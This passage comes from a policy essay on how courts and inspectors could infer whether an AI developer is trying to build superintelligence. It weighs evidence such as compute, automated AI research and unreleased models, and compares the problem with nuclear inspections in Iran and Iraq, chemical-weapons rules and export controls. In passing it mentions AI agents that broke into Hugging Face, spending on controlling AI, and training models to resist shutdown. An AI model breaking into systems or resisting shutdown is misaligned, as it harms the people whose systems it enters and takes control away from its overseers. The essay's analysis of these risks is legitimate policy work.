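| Size of training runs | The developer, and perhaps its cloud provider | A better commercial model | Poorly |
| Data-centre commitments | Almost anyone, roughly | More customers | Poorly |
| Share of computing power spent on research | The developer and its auditors | Next year's products | Fairly well, if the company turns away profitable business |
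| AI systems doing AI research | The developer and evaluators with inside access | Cheaper engineering | Poorly for coding help, better if AI chooses the research |
| Hiring | Readers of job advertisements; insiders for full records | Ordinary products need the same skills | Poorly |
| Models kept for internal use | Insiders, unless the company discloses them | Safety testing or high running costs | Poorly, unless the company never plans to sell them |
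| Capability targets | Insiders | Beating rivals | Well, if the target far exceeds what any product needs |
| Spending on controlling AI systems | Insiders, and readers of published research | Present AI agents need supervision too | Poorly |

### Training runs and data centres

Legislators like to use the size of training runs because a developer can count the operations and report a number. That number became less informative in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26.

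Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 instead, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation somewhat more credible.

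A large training run was already only weak evidence that a developer intends to build superintelligence. Because of Kaplan's disclosure, modest training runs are also no longer good evidence that a developer is far from superintelligence or isn't trying to build it.

Outsiders can rarely see the size of a training run. The research group Epoch AI estimates developers' total computing power from the electricity their data centres draw, their cloud bills and the campuses that cloud companies build for them. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The evidence on Anthropic conflicts. An OpenAI memo to investors implied that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud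 computing in 2025.

Even someone who knew a developer's exact total computing power would learn little from it about a single training run. An H100 chip can theoretically perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Assuming chips achieve 40% of that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 16,000 of them three months, using roughly 1% of OpenAI's estimated capacity. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would take about 160 chips the same time.

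Data-centre spending is easier to observe but harder to interpret. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its revenue that quarter was 1.72 times this expense, according to the research firm Sacra, which notes that the expense covers more than serving customers. The total is therefore consistent with a company trying to build superintelligence, but also with one struggling to meet customer demand. A new data centre may not be for frontier AI, since Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other uses.

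### What inspectors could verify

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares ten ways countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Some, such as satellite images and monitoring of energy use, need no cooperation. Others need permission to enter a data centre, or special rules for chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the record could have produced the snapshots.

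These methods could show that a developer had carried out an unauthorised run or lied about its size, but not what the developer wanted the model for.

Kaplan's disclosure makes even the narrower task harder. backslashN calls it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One such proposal would let researchers publish better algorithms, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less computing power than people thought, inspectors have many more clusters to watch. But a run with a fiftieth of 10^26 operations would still exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24, so the disclosure is a stronger argument against high thresholds than against monitoring.

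Inspectors would learn more from inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These plans are voluntary, and a company under criminal investigation would have good reason to withdraw them.

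### Research before customers

A company that cares only about profit will serve a paying customer before it runs another experiment, unless it expects the experiment to earn more later. How a company divides its computing power between research and customers is therefore better evidence of its intent than the total amount.

In 2025 most of Anthropic's computing expenses went to research and training, according to Epoch AI. By April 2026 its paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an interview that there was a level of computing power for model development that "we will not go below", even if customers became harder to serve. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* infers that Anthropic deliberately chose the usage limits to protect research.

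There are two good innocent explanations. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be, so shortages can be honest mistakes. Rao's interview suggests that protecting research makes commercial sense, because customers switch to a new model as soon as it appears. A developer that neglected its next model to serve current customers might soon lose some of them.

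An investigator would need to compare the revenue a company gave up with what it expected the research to earn. If the example developer turned away $2 billion of coding business to train a model that it expected to bring in $5 billion, that would be ordinary investment. If its forecasts showed no resulting product, the lost revenue would be much stronger evidence of another aim. The investigator should also look at several years of figures, because a company can quickly change how it allocates computing power. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers who moved computing power away from improving their models could later move it back.

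### AI that does AI research

The most detailed outside study of automated research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

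METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. A court could order Anthropic to produce the redacted evidence.

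The 80% figure is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power for experiments, and that this extra power accounts for some of the acceleration. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

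Neither estimate shows what Anthropic was trying to build. Any software company would like its engineers to work twice as fast, and much of what Anthropic describes is ordinary engineering that a bank might also use Claude for. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase. In April Claude had shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which an engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

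Another Anthropic project looks more like what the drafters of a ban have in mind. The company had a group of AI agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in safety research. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap between the weaker and stronger models in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

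Investigators should therefore ask who chooses the experiments, because a company can save most of its engineering costs without handing that choice to AI. The answer is still imperfect evidence of intent. A company might let AI choose experiments because the AI chooses well, and the agents in this case were working on safety.

Hiring is a weaker indicator. Job advertisements are public, but an engineer who makes training cheaper is useful to every AI company, and only insiders can see what new recruits do. In Tadepalli's model the labour can come from people or AI, so a company close to an automated researcher might stop hiring while running many more experiments, and an investigator who looked only for a recruitment drive would miss it.

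### Unreleased models, targets and controls

Anthropic's December charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed an unreleased model that month. Inspectors who tested only public products would have had an outdated picture of both companies. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump in otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

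Companies have ordinary reasons to hold a model back for a few months, such as safety tests or a shortage of chips to run it on. It would be more suspicious if a company used its best model for its own research for a year with no plan to sell it. That would still not be conclusive, because a trading firm might also keep a useful program to itself.

Capability targets are better evidence because they describe the abilities a developer is working towards. METR's researchers saw forecasts of a future model's scores, which outsiders normally cannot see. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next.

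A low target for loss would show that a developer wanted a strong model, but not how the developer meant to use it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could also manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues point out that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, since −ln 0 is infinite. They expect auditors to catch a trick that obvious, but catching subtler ones might require a close reading of the training data and algorithms.

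Spending on control is the hardest indicator to interpret. A company that expected to build something smarter than its staff would want to know how to restrain it, but companies also need to control AI that nobody calls superintelligent, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Academics also study the control of superintelligence with no plan to build it. Low spending is inconclusive too, because the company may have modest aims or may be pursuing superintelligence recklessly.

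### Likelihood ratios

The ratio used earlier for the example developer's mission statement is a likelihood ratio. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the final odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio for each piece.

Suppose that one developer in five is pursuing superintelligence, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Seen in superintelligence projects | Seen in other projects | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
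|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| Very large training run | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.30 to 1 | 23% |
| Work on automating AI research | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.45 to 1 | 31% |
| Forgone product revenue | 50% | 10% | 5 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |

A probability of 69% is enough for a civil finding but not for a criminal conviction. Courts don't put a number on the criminal standard, but if it were 95%, the product of the three ratios would have to be 76 instead of 8.9.

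Forgone revenue raises the probability most because it is rare among other projects, although only half of the superintelligence projects show it. The example developer has completed a very large training run and plans an automated researcher, which brings the probability that it intends to build superintelligence to 31%. If its records showed that it always put paying customers first, the ratio for that fact would be 50% divided by 90%, and the probability would fall back to 20%.

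The answer also depends on the starting odds. If only one developer in ten had the aim, the same three facts would raise the probability to just under 50%, which doesn't meet even the civil standard. A prosecutor could use the company's mission statement to justify higher starting odds, but could not then count it again as evidence.

The same method can measure the effect of Kaplan's disclosure. On the table's figures, only 5% of superintelligence projects do not need a very large run, compared with 20% of others, so proof that a developer had never carried one out would reduce the final probability from 69% to 32%. If better algorithms meant that only 50% of superintelligence projects and 45% of others needed such a run, the same proof would reduce the probability only to 63% and would lose most of its value as a defence.

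### When the evidence overlaps

The calculation assumed that the three indicators were independent among developers with the same aim, but they probably aren't. As Tadepalli argues, AI that speeds up research gives a company a reason to use more computing power for experiments. If chips are scarce, the company may have to divert that power from serving customers. A single decision to automate research could then produce all three facts in the table.

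Suppose, as an extreme case, that every developer that forgoes revenue also automates research and carries out a very large run. All three facts would then appear together as often as forgone revenue does, in 50% of superintelligence projects and 10% of others. The other two facts would add no further evidence, so the combined ratio would be 5 instead of 8.9, and the final probability would be 56% instead of 69%.

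The multiplication could also understate the strength of the evidence, if ordinary companies often did each of these three things but almost never did them together. But nobody has a large sample of developers with known aims to measure this from. A court would have to ask what else could have caused the facts, such as a chip shortage, and give more weight to a fact that the shortage could not explain, such as a decision never to sell a finished model.

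## How nuclear inspectors infer a weapons purpose

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades trying to work out governments' aims from equipment that also has ordinary uses. Their main difficulty is enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb typically needs about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce uranium for either. A country that has enriched uranium to 20% has already done roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to make it bomb-grade.

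The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most countries from manufacturing nuclear weapons, but doesn't define "manufacture". It also recognises their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. If "manufacture" meant only final assembly, a country could lawfully make every part of a bomb as long as it didn't assemble them, but if it meant every step that might help to make a bomb, the treaty would outlaw much of the nuclear power industry.

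### The Foster criteria

William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested a way between these readings in his Senate testimony on the treaty. He said that facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". His examples were building an experimental prototype and producing components relevant only to a nuclear explosive. The physicist James Acton quotes the testimony in *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008).

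In the second example, inspectors use what an object can do to infer what a government wants. If no peaceful programme would ever make a certain part, making it reveals a weapons purpose, even without an incriminating memo. Such a part would have an enormous likelihood ratio, the measure applied earlier to evidence about AI developers.

Foster also listed activities that would not by themselves break the treaty if inspectors could check them, including enriching uranium and stockpiling it for a peaceful programme. Acton objects that peaceful intent is "impossible to determine in practice". He is right about a centrifuge plant, which looks much the same whether its purpose is peaceful or military, but a prototype bomb is evidence of a weapons purpose.

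Views differ on which nuclear activities are permitted. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, includes a strict reading under which a permitted activity must have a conceivable civilian application and be open to international inspection. The slides also quote Henri Eschauzier, a Dutch delegate who argued in May 1968 for a "clear presumption" that countries receiving nuclear assistance would not use it for weapons.

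### The evidence against Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, published its most detailed case about a weapons purpose in November 2011, in an annex to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011). The annex covered twelve areas of Iranian activity, from programme management to the fuse of a warhead. One unnamed government supplied much of the evidence, in over a thousand pages of letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings. More than ten governments sent other material. The agency added satellite images, scientific papers, interviews and Iran's answers, and judged the information "overall, credible" because the sources agreed on technical details, people and dates.

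Some of the activities had civilian uses. People connected with the programme had tried to buy high-speed cameras, electronic switches and neutron sources, which ordinary laboratories also buy. Other activities were "specific to nuclear weapons". Two governments reported that Iran had modelled how a bomb's uranium core would behave under shock compression and how large the explosion would be. The IAEA could not see any other use for such studies.

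The agency's best reasoning was about a missile payload. According to the documents, Iranian engineers spent 2002 and 2003 working out how to fit a new spherical payload into the Shahab 3. IAEA analysts listed six possible payloads: a biological, chemical, conventional or nuclear weapon, a device for producing an electromagnetic pulse, or a satellite. They rated each from likely to impossible by comparing it with features in the documents, first one at a time and then all together. These features included the payload's weight, its multiple detonators, a high-voltage generator, the lack of any way to release the contents, and a sketch of a 400-metre test shaft. The analysts concluded that they could rule out every non-nuclear payload that might be designed to explode in the air.

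In May 2008, Iranian officials agreed that the information in the documents would amount to a nuclear weapons programme if it was true, but said the documents were forgeries. So the two sides more or less agreed on what the project would have been for, and were arguing about whether it had existed. The IAEA thought forgery unlikely because the documents were so extensive, complex and consistent.

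Inspectors also needed to connect the missile work to nuclear material. One project in the documents concerned a source of uranium for secret enrichment, and another concerned the missile. In 2008 the agency could not show Iran any link between the two. It later saw documents connecting them, which made an innocent explanation of either harder to believe.

### How Iran's explanations fared

In July 2015, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a timetable for settling the remaining questions, and Iran supplied written explanations. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) records how inspectors tested those explanations.

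Iran had developed exploding bridgewire detonators, which can fire several explosive charges at almost exactly the same moment. An implosion bomb needs that precision to compress its core evenly. Iran said it had wanted safer detonators after a series of accidents, and gave the inspectors a list of five. The dates did not fit, and the accidents had nothing to do with the detonator programme. Iran then listed six more accidents whose dates did fit, but at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also said its oil industry wanted the detonators for cutting equipment in deep boreholes, a use the inspectors accepted as consistent with industry practice. But Iran dated that need to about 2007, several years after it had developed the detonators.

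| Activity | Iran's explanation | IAEA's assessment in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding bridgewire detonators | Safety, and later oil wells | Relevant to a nuclear device, but civilian and conventional military use was growing |
| A system for setting off explosives at many points at once | Conventional munitions | Relevant to a nuclear device and to a few other applications |
| A building at the Parchin military site, thought to have housed an explosives chamber | It had always stored chemicals for making explosives | Soil and surface samples and satellite images did not support this |
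| Computer models of a nuclear device | The studies never took place | Iran did the modelling, but it was incomplete and fragmented |
| Fitting a new payload to the Shahab 3 | Iran had called the documents forgeries | Two of the workshops in the documents existed; no other new information |

Some of the evidence became weaker on inspection. Inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock:

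material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In August 2011, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured 19.8 kg less natural uranium at a Tehran laboratory than the 270.7 kg Iran had declared. The shortfall might have meant that someone had taken uranium for weapons experiments. In 2014 the IAEA re-evaluated the figures and concluded that the difference was within normal measurement uncertainty. It also found that Iran's suspected secret process for making uranium salts was technically flawed and worse than one Iran already used openly.

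The IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some technical skills. The agency had no credible indications of such activities after 2009. It did not determine whether Iran's leaders had ever resolved to build a bomb. The activities would also be consistent with a government that wanted to know whether it could build one.

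### Governments and intent

Ten years later the agency had more evidence about the old programme. In May 2025 it concluded that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and it found "no credible indications" of a similar undeclared programme still under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Yet in June its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that he could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful (UN News, 2025). The two statements are consistent, because inspectors who have found no weapons programme may still have too many unanswered questions to certify that none exists.

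US intelligence agencies went further, because their job includes assessing what foreign leaders have decided. In 2025 they judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. When asked about Tulsi Gabbard, who had delivered the assessment, President Trump said "She's wrong" (both statements are in Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026)). Israel and some experts contended that Iran had secretly preserved key parts of its warhead work, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*. Iran, by contrast, argued that the absence of evidence of military diversion reaffirmed that the programme was peaceful, in the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* from its Permanent Mission in Vienna.

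Inspectors sealed some 440 kg of highly enriched uranium on their last visit before Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, according to UN News (2026). At 60% enrichment, that contains about 264 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA assumes a country could make one bomb from roughly 25 kg, so the stockpile held enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. In FRONTLINE's *Rafael Grossi* (2026), Grossi said Iran had accumulated it "without any justifiable reason". But he also said that inspectors could not conclude whether Iran intended to build a bomb, according to Dawn. Iran might have wanted a weapon, the ability to make one quickly, or something valuable to trade away in negotiations.

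In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran, Gabbard testified that Iran had "maintained intention" to rebuild its enrichment programme, according to Al-Monitor's *Gabbard no sign Iran was rebuilding nuclear program after June strikes* (2026). Intending to enrich uranium does not mean intending to build a bomb, just as an AI company's intention to automate research does not mean it intends to build superintelligence.

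Since the bombing, inspectors have known much less even about what Iran is doing. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks began. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only site the agency had inspected in the previous quarter was the Bushehr power station. When FRONTLINE asked Grossi about signs of a revived weapons programme, he said there was some activity but he could not say what it was for until he had inspected it.

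### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Nuclear inspectors once missed a weapons programme in Iraq, and intelligence agencies later inferred one that did not exist. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but failed to detect a large secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered and dismantled after the war. American analysts remembered the missed programme in 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes.

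The CIA believed Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, because they were strong enough and their specifications seemed stricter than a cheaper product would need. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely casings for artillery rockets, since Iraq already had a rocket of the same diameter made from the same alloy. In October 2002, most of the intelligence agencies nevertheless judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

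IAEA inspectors went to Iraq, visited the factories and read the rocket engineers' documents. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that the tubes were probably for rockets. He also said that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the US government had sent to look for the weapons, reported that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991.

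The tubes could be used in rockets or, with modifications, in centrifuges. Analysts misread the purchase partly because they asked whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. It would have been more useful to ask how often a country with no centrifuge programme would buy them, and a country that made rockets would buy them quite often.

Analysts also treated missing evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception. Missing evidence sometimes does indicate deception, and the changes Iran made at Parchin before inspectors arrived were a good reason for suspicion. But if finding centrifuges would have raised the probability that Iraq had a weapons programme, a thorough search that found none had to lower it. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it counted suspicious emails as evidence of guilt and their absence as evidence of a cover-up, because it would then find every company guilty.

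The Iraq Survey Group believed that Saddam wanted to restore his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and that he had left his enemies unsure whether he had weapons partly to deter Iran. So the intelligence agencies, though wrong about what Iraq was doing, were less wrong about what Saddam wanted. A court enforcing a ban on superintelligence could make the reverse mistake if it found that a chief executive wants to build it and assumed that his engineers are doing so.

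### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. It counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

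A limit on quantity makes a rule about purpose easier to enforce. For example, thiodiglycol is an ingredient in some inks and a precursor of mustard gas. A factory owner may say he only wants to make ink. Inspectors cannot check his intentions directly, but they can work out how much thiodiglycol his ink sales require. If he has bought fifty times that amount, making ink does not explain the purchase.

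The criterion also covers chemicals nobody had thought of when diplomats wrote the convention. Governments did not add the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals until after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, but the convention already prohibited using them as a poison. Such a criterion would be a great advantage in AI, where a statute listing dangerous training methods might be out of date within months.

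Prosecutors can try to apply a definition this broad to ordinary crimes. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the law that implements the convention against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, letterbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court held that the law did not cover an ordinary local assault, because Congress had not clearly said that it should.

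An inspector applying the quantity test to the example developer would ask whether a training run of 10^26 operations is consistent with making a coding product. It almost always would be. Unlike an ink factory, which has no use for surplus thiodiglycol, the company can justify nearly any amount of computing power by pointing to its competitors, because a coding product usually improves with more.

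The type of ability is more promising evidence. A coding assistant, for example, does not need to be good at manipulating people. But general models pick up abilities that their developers did not seek, so an unneeded skill would prove little by itself. Records showing that the company deliberately trained the model in that skill would be much better evidence of another purpose.

### Looking for a step with no ordinary use

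The nuclear comparison is weakest for the finished product. A bomb has hardly any peaceful use, and the treaty bans other nuclear explosive devices along with weapons, which rules out the few peaceful uses that people have proposed, such as digging canals. That is why inspectors can find parts that are useful only for a bomb. A superintelligent system would be useful for nearly everything if anyone could control it, and each improvement on the way there is likely to have paying customers.

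Automated research comes closest to being a step specific to building superintelligence, but a company might want it only to save time and salaries. Training a model to resist being shut down has fewer commercial uses, but it would be a poor test of intent. Safety researchers deliberately build small models that misbehave in order to study them, so inspectors who searched for such training would catch some academics. They would also miss the example developer, because most companies that wanted superintelligence would want it to obey them.

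AI also lacks a material that inspectors can account for. Chips are the nearest equivalent, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement relies on monitoring them, but counting chips does not reveal what they computed. The trained model is even harder to track because, unlike uranium, it can be copied. A developer can send a copy abroad and still have the original when inspectors arrive.

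The method behind the missile chart would transfer to AI better than Foster's test would. If inspectors found an unreleased system at the example developer, they could list the possible explanations, including a future coding product, an internal tool, a safety experiment and a step towards superintelligence, and compare each with the system's features. A planned release date would favour the coding product. If the system had no planned users, had targets far beyond any human programmer and was already designing its successor, the coding product would be a poor explanation, and the safety experiment would need a written protocol to support it.

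The same kind of inference would be rougher for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons, because nobody has seen a completed superintelligence project, whereas the IAEA's analysts knew what chemical and nuclear warheads look like. AI inspectors would therefore depend heavily on records that connect one piece of work to another, like the documents linking Iran's uranium to its missile. At the example developer, the equivalent might be a document linking the automated researcher to a system that no product on the roadmap requires. The IAEA received many of its documents from foreign governments, but an AI regulator might have to get such records from an employee.

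## Export controls that turn on what a supplier knows

Regulators could also learn about a developer's plans from its suppliers. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer uses and for how long, and its sales staff have usually asked what the chips are for. Export control officials have relied on suppliers in this way for decades, because no government can list every pump, valve and computer that might help somebody build a weapon.

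### Catch-all controls

Export control usually starts from a list of sensitive goods that need a licence. A catch-all control extends the requirement to unlisted goods if the exporter knows or is told that the buyer will put them to a prohibited use. A typical example is section 744.2 of the US Export Administration Regulations, eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*. It requires a licence to send any item under the regulations to most countries if the exporter knows the buyer will use the item "directly or indirectly" in nuclear explosive activities, which include research. An ordinary laboratory pump might need no licence if the buyer is a dairy, but would need one if the exporter knew the buyer was designing a bomb.

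Part 744 of the regulations has similar rules for missiles, chemical and biological weapons, certain supercomputers and military intelligence, according to an overview from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs these controls. The military-intelligence rule applies if the item is intended "entirely or in part" for that use, so an exporter cannot defend a sale by showing that the buyer would mostly use it for something harmless.

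Under these rules, the exporter needs a licence to make the sale. Officials reviewing the application consider, among other things, whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. The exporter has to recognise when to apply, but does not have to decide whether its customer is building a weapon.

### What an exporter "knows"

In section 772.1, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge of a circumstance to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. A supplier can therefore "know" what a customer will do next year if it is aware that the conduct is highly probable, whereas the *Model Penal Code* requires practical certainty about future results.

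The standard is familiar to American companies. It has been in the export regulations since 1996 and in the US law against bribing foreign officials since 1988, according to an article on NYU's compliance blog. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to lower it by asking what a reasonable person would have known and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". The current definition still requires a high probability, without giving a percentage. An exporter that goes ahead without a licence can face a civil penalty on this basis, but a prison sentence requires proof of a wilful violation.

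An exporter may take its customer at its word unless it notices a red flag, the regulators' term for an abnormal circumstance suggesting that the goods may be going to a forbidden use or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. An exporter that notices a red flag must make inquiries. If the customer explains the order satisfactorily, the sale can proceed. Otherwise, the exporter should drop it or apply for a licence. The bureau also warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff not to let customers discuss what they want the product for.

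The bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular sale needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the buyer will misuse the goods. The company then needs the licence whatever it believes about the buyer, and it must stop even a shipment already in transit until it has one. The US government used this power in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. A company that has received no letter must still act on what it knows.

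### Awareness and suspicion in Europe

Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021) requires an exporter to get authorisation for unlisted goods if the authorities inform it that the goods are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods exported without permission. If the exporter is aware of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorisation. Member states may also require authorisation when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

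Britain chose the stricter rule for weapons of mass destruction while it was still an EU member. Under article 6 of *The Export Control Order 2008*, an exporter with grounds for suspecting that unlisted goods may be for such weapons cannot send them unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and satisfied itself that they are not. For ordinary military uses, the control applies only if the exporter is aware of the use or has received written notice, according to the UK government's *Military end-use controls*.

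The table compares these rules with the reporting duty in clause 12 of the UK superintelligence bill, as it stood in ControlAI's May draft.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| US sections 744.2 and 744.22 | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability | Get a licence |
| US "is informed" letter | The letter | Get a licence |
| EU Article 4, official notice | The notice | Get authorisation |
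| EU Article 4, exporter's awareness | Awareness of the use | Notify the authorities and await their decision |
| UK Export Control Order, article 6 | Grounds for suspicion | Stop, unless enquiries remove the suspicion |
| UK bill, clause 12(10) | Knowledge or suspicion that a customer is using the resource in connection with an offence | Report it |

### A customer with two names

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls. It had sold design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology. In February 2015 the Commerce Department had put the university on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods, because it believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's staff in China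 kept selling to the university by using another name for it, Central South CAD Center.

Prosecutors could prove knowledge with a May 2015 email in which Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the CAD Center's name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Some employees also hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security settled a parallel civil case on the basis of what Cadence had "reason to know". *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) treats this as an escalation in the bureau's use of the "high probability" standard and puts the combined resolution at $140 million.

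This was unusually good evidence. In another case, the bureau relied on a tip-off that the exporter may never have read, and GW Thompson Law questioned whether the tip-off alone could prove that the exporter "knew" it was breaking the law.

Even in the Cadence case, prosecutors only had to prove that the company knew who its customer was. They did not have to show what the university meant to do with the design tools, because officials had already judged that when they put the university on the list. Sanders and Casar name export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence in other countries, and a government enforcing a superintelligence ban could list foreign AI laboratories in the same way. Intelligence agencies, rather than chip sellers, would then have to make the difficult judgement about a laboratory's aim, though they would not necessarily make it well.

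### The 2025 guidance on training AI

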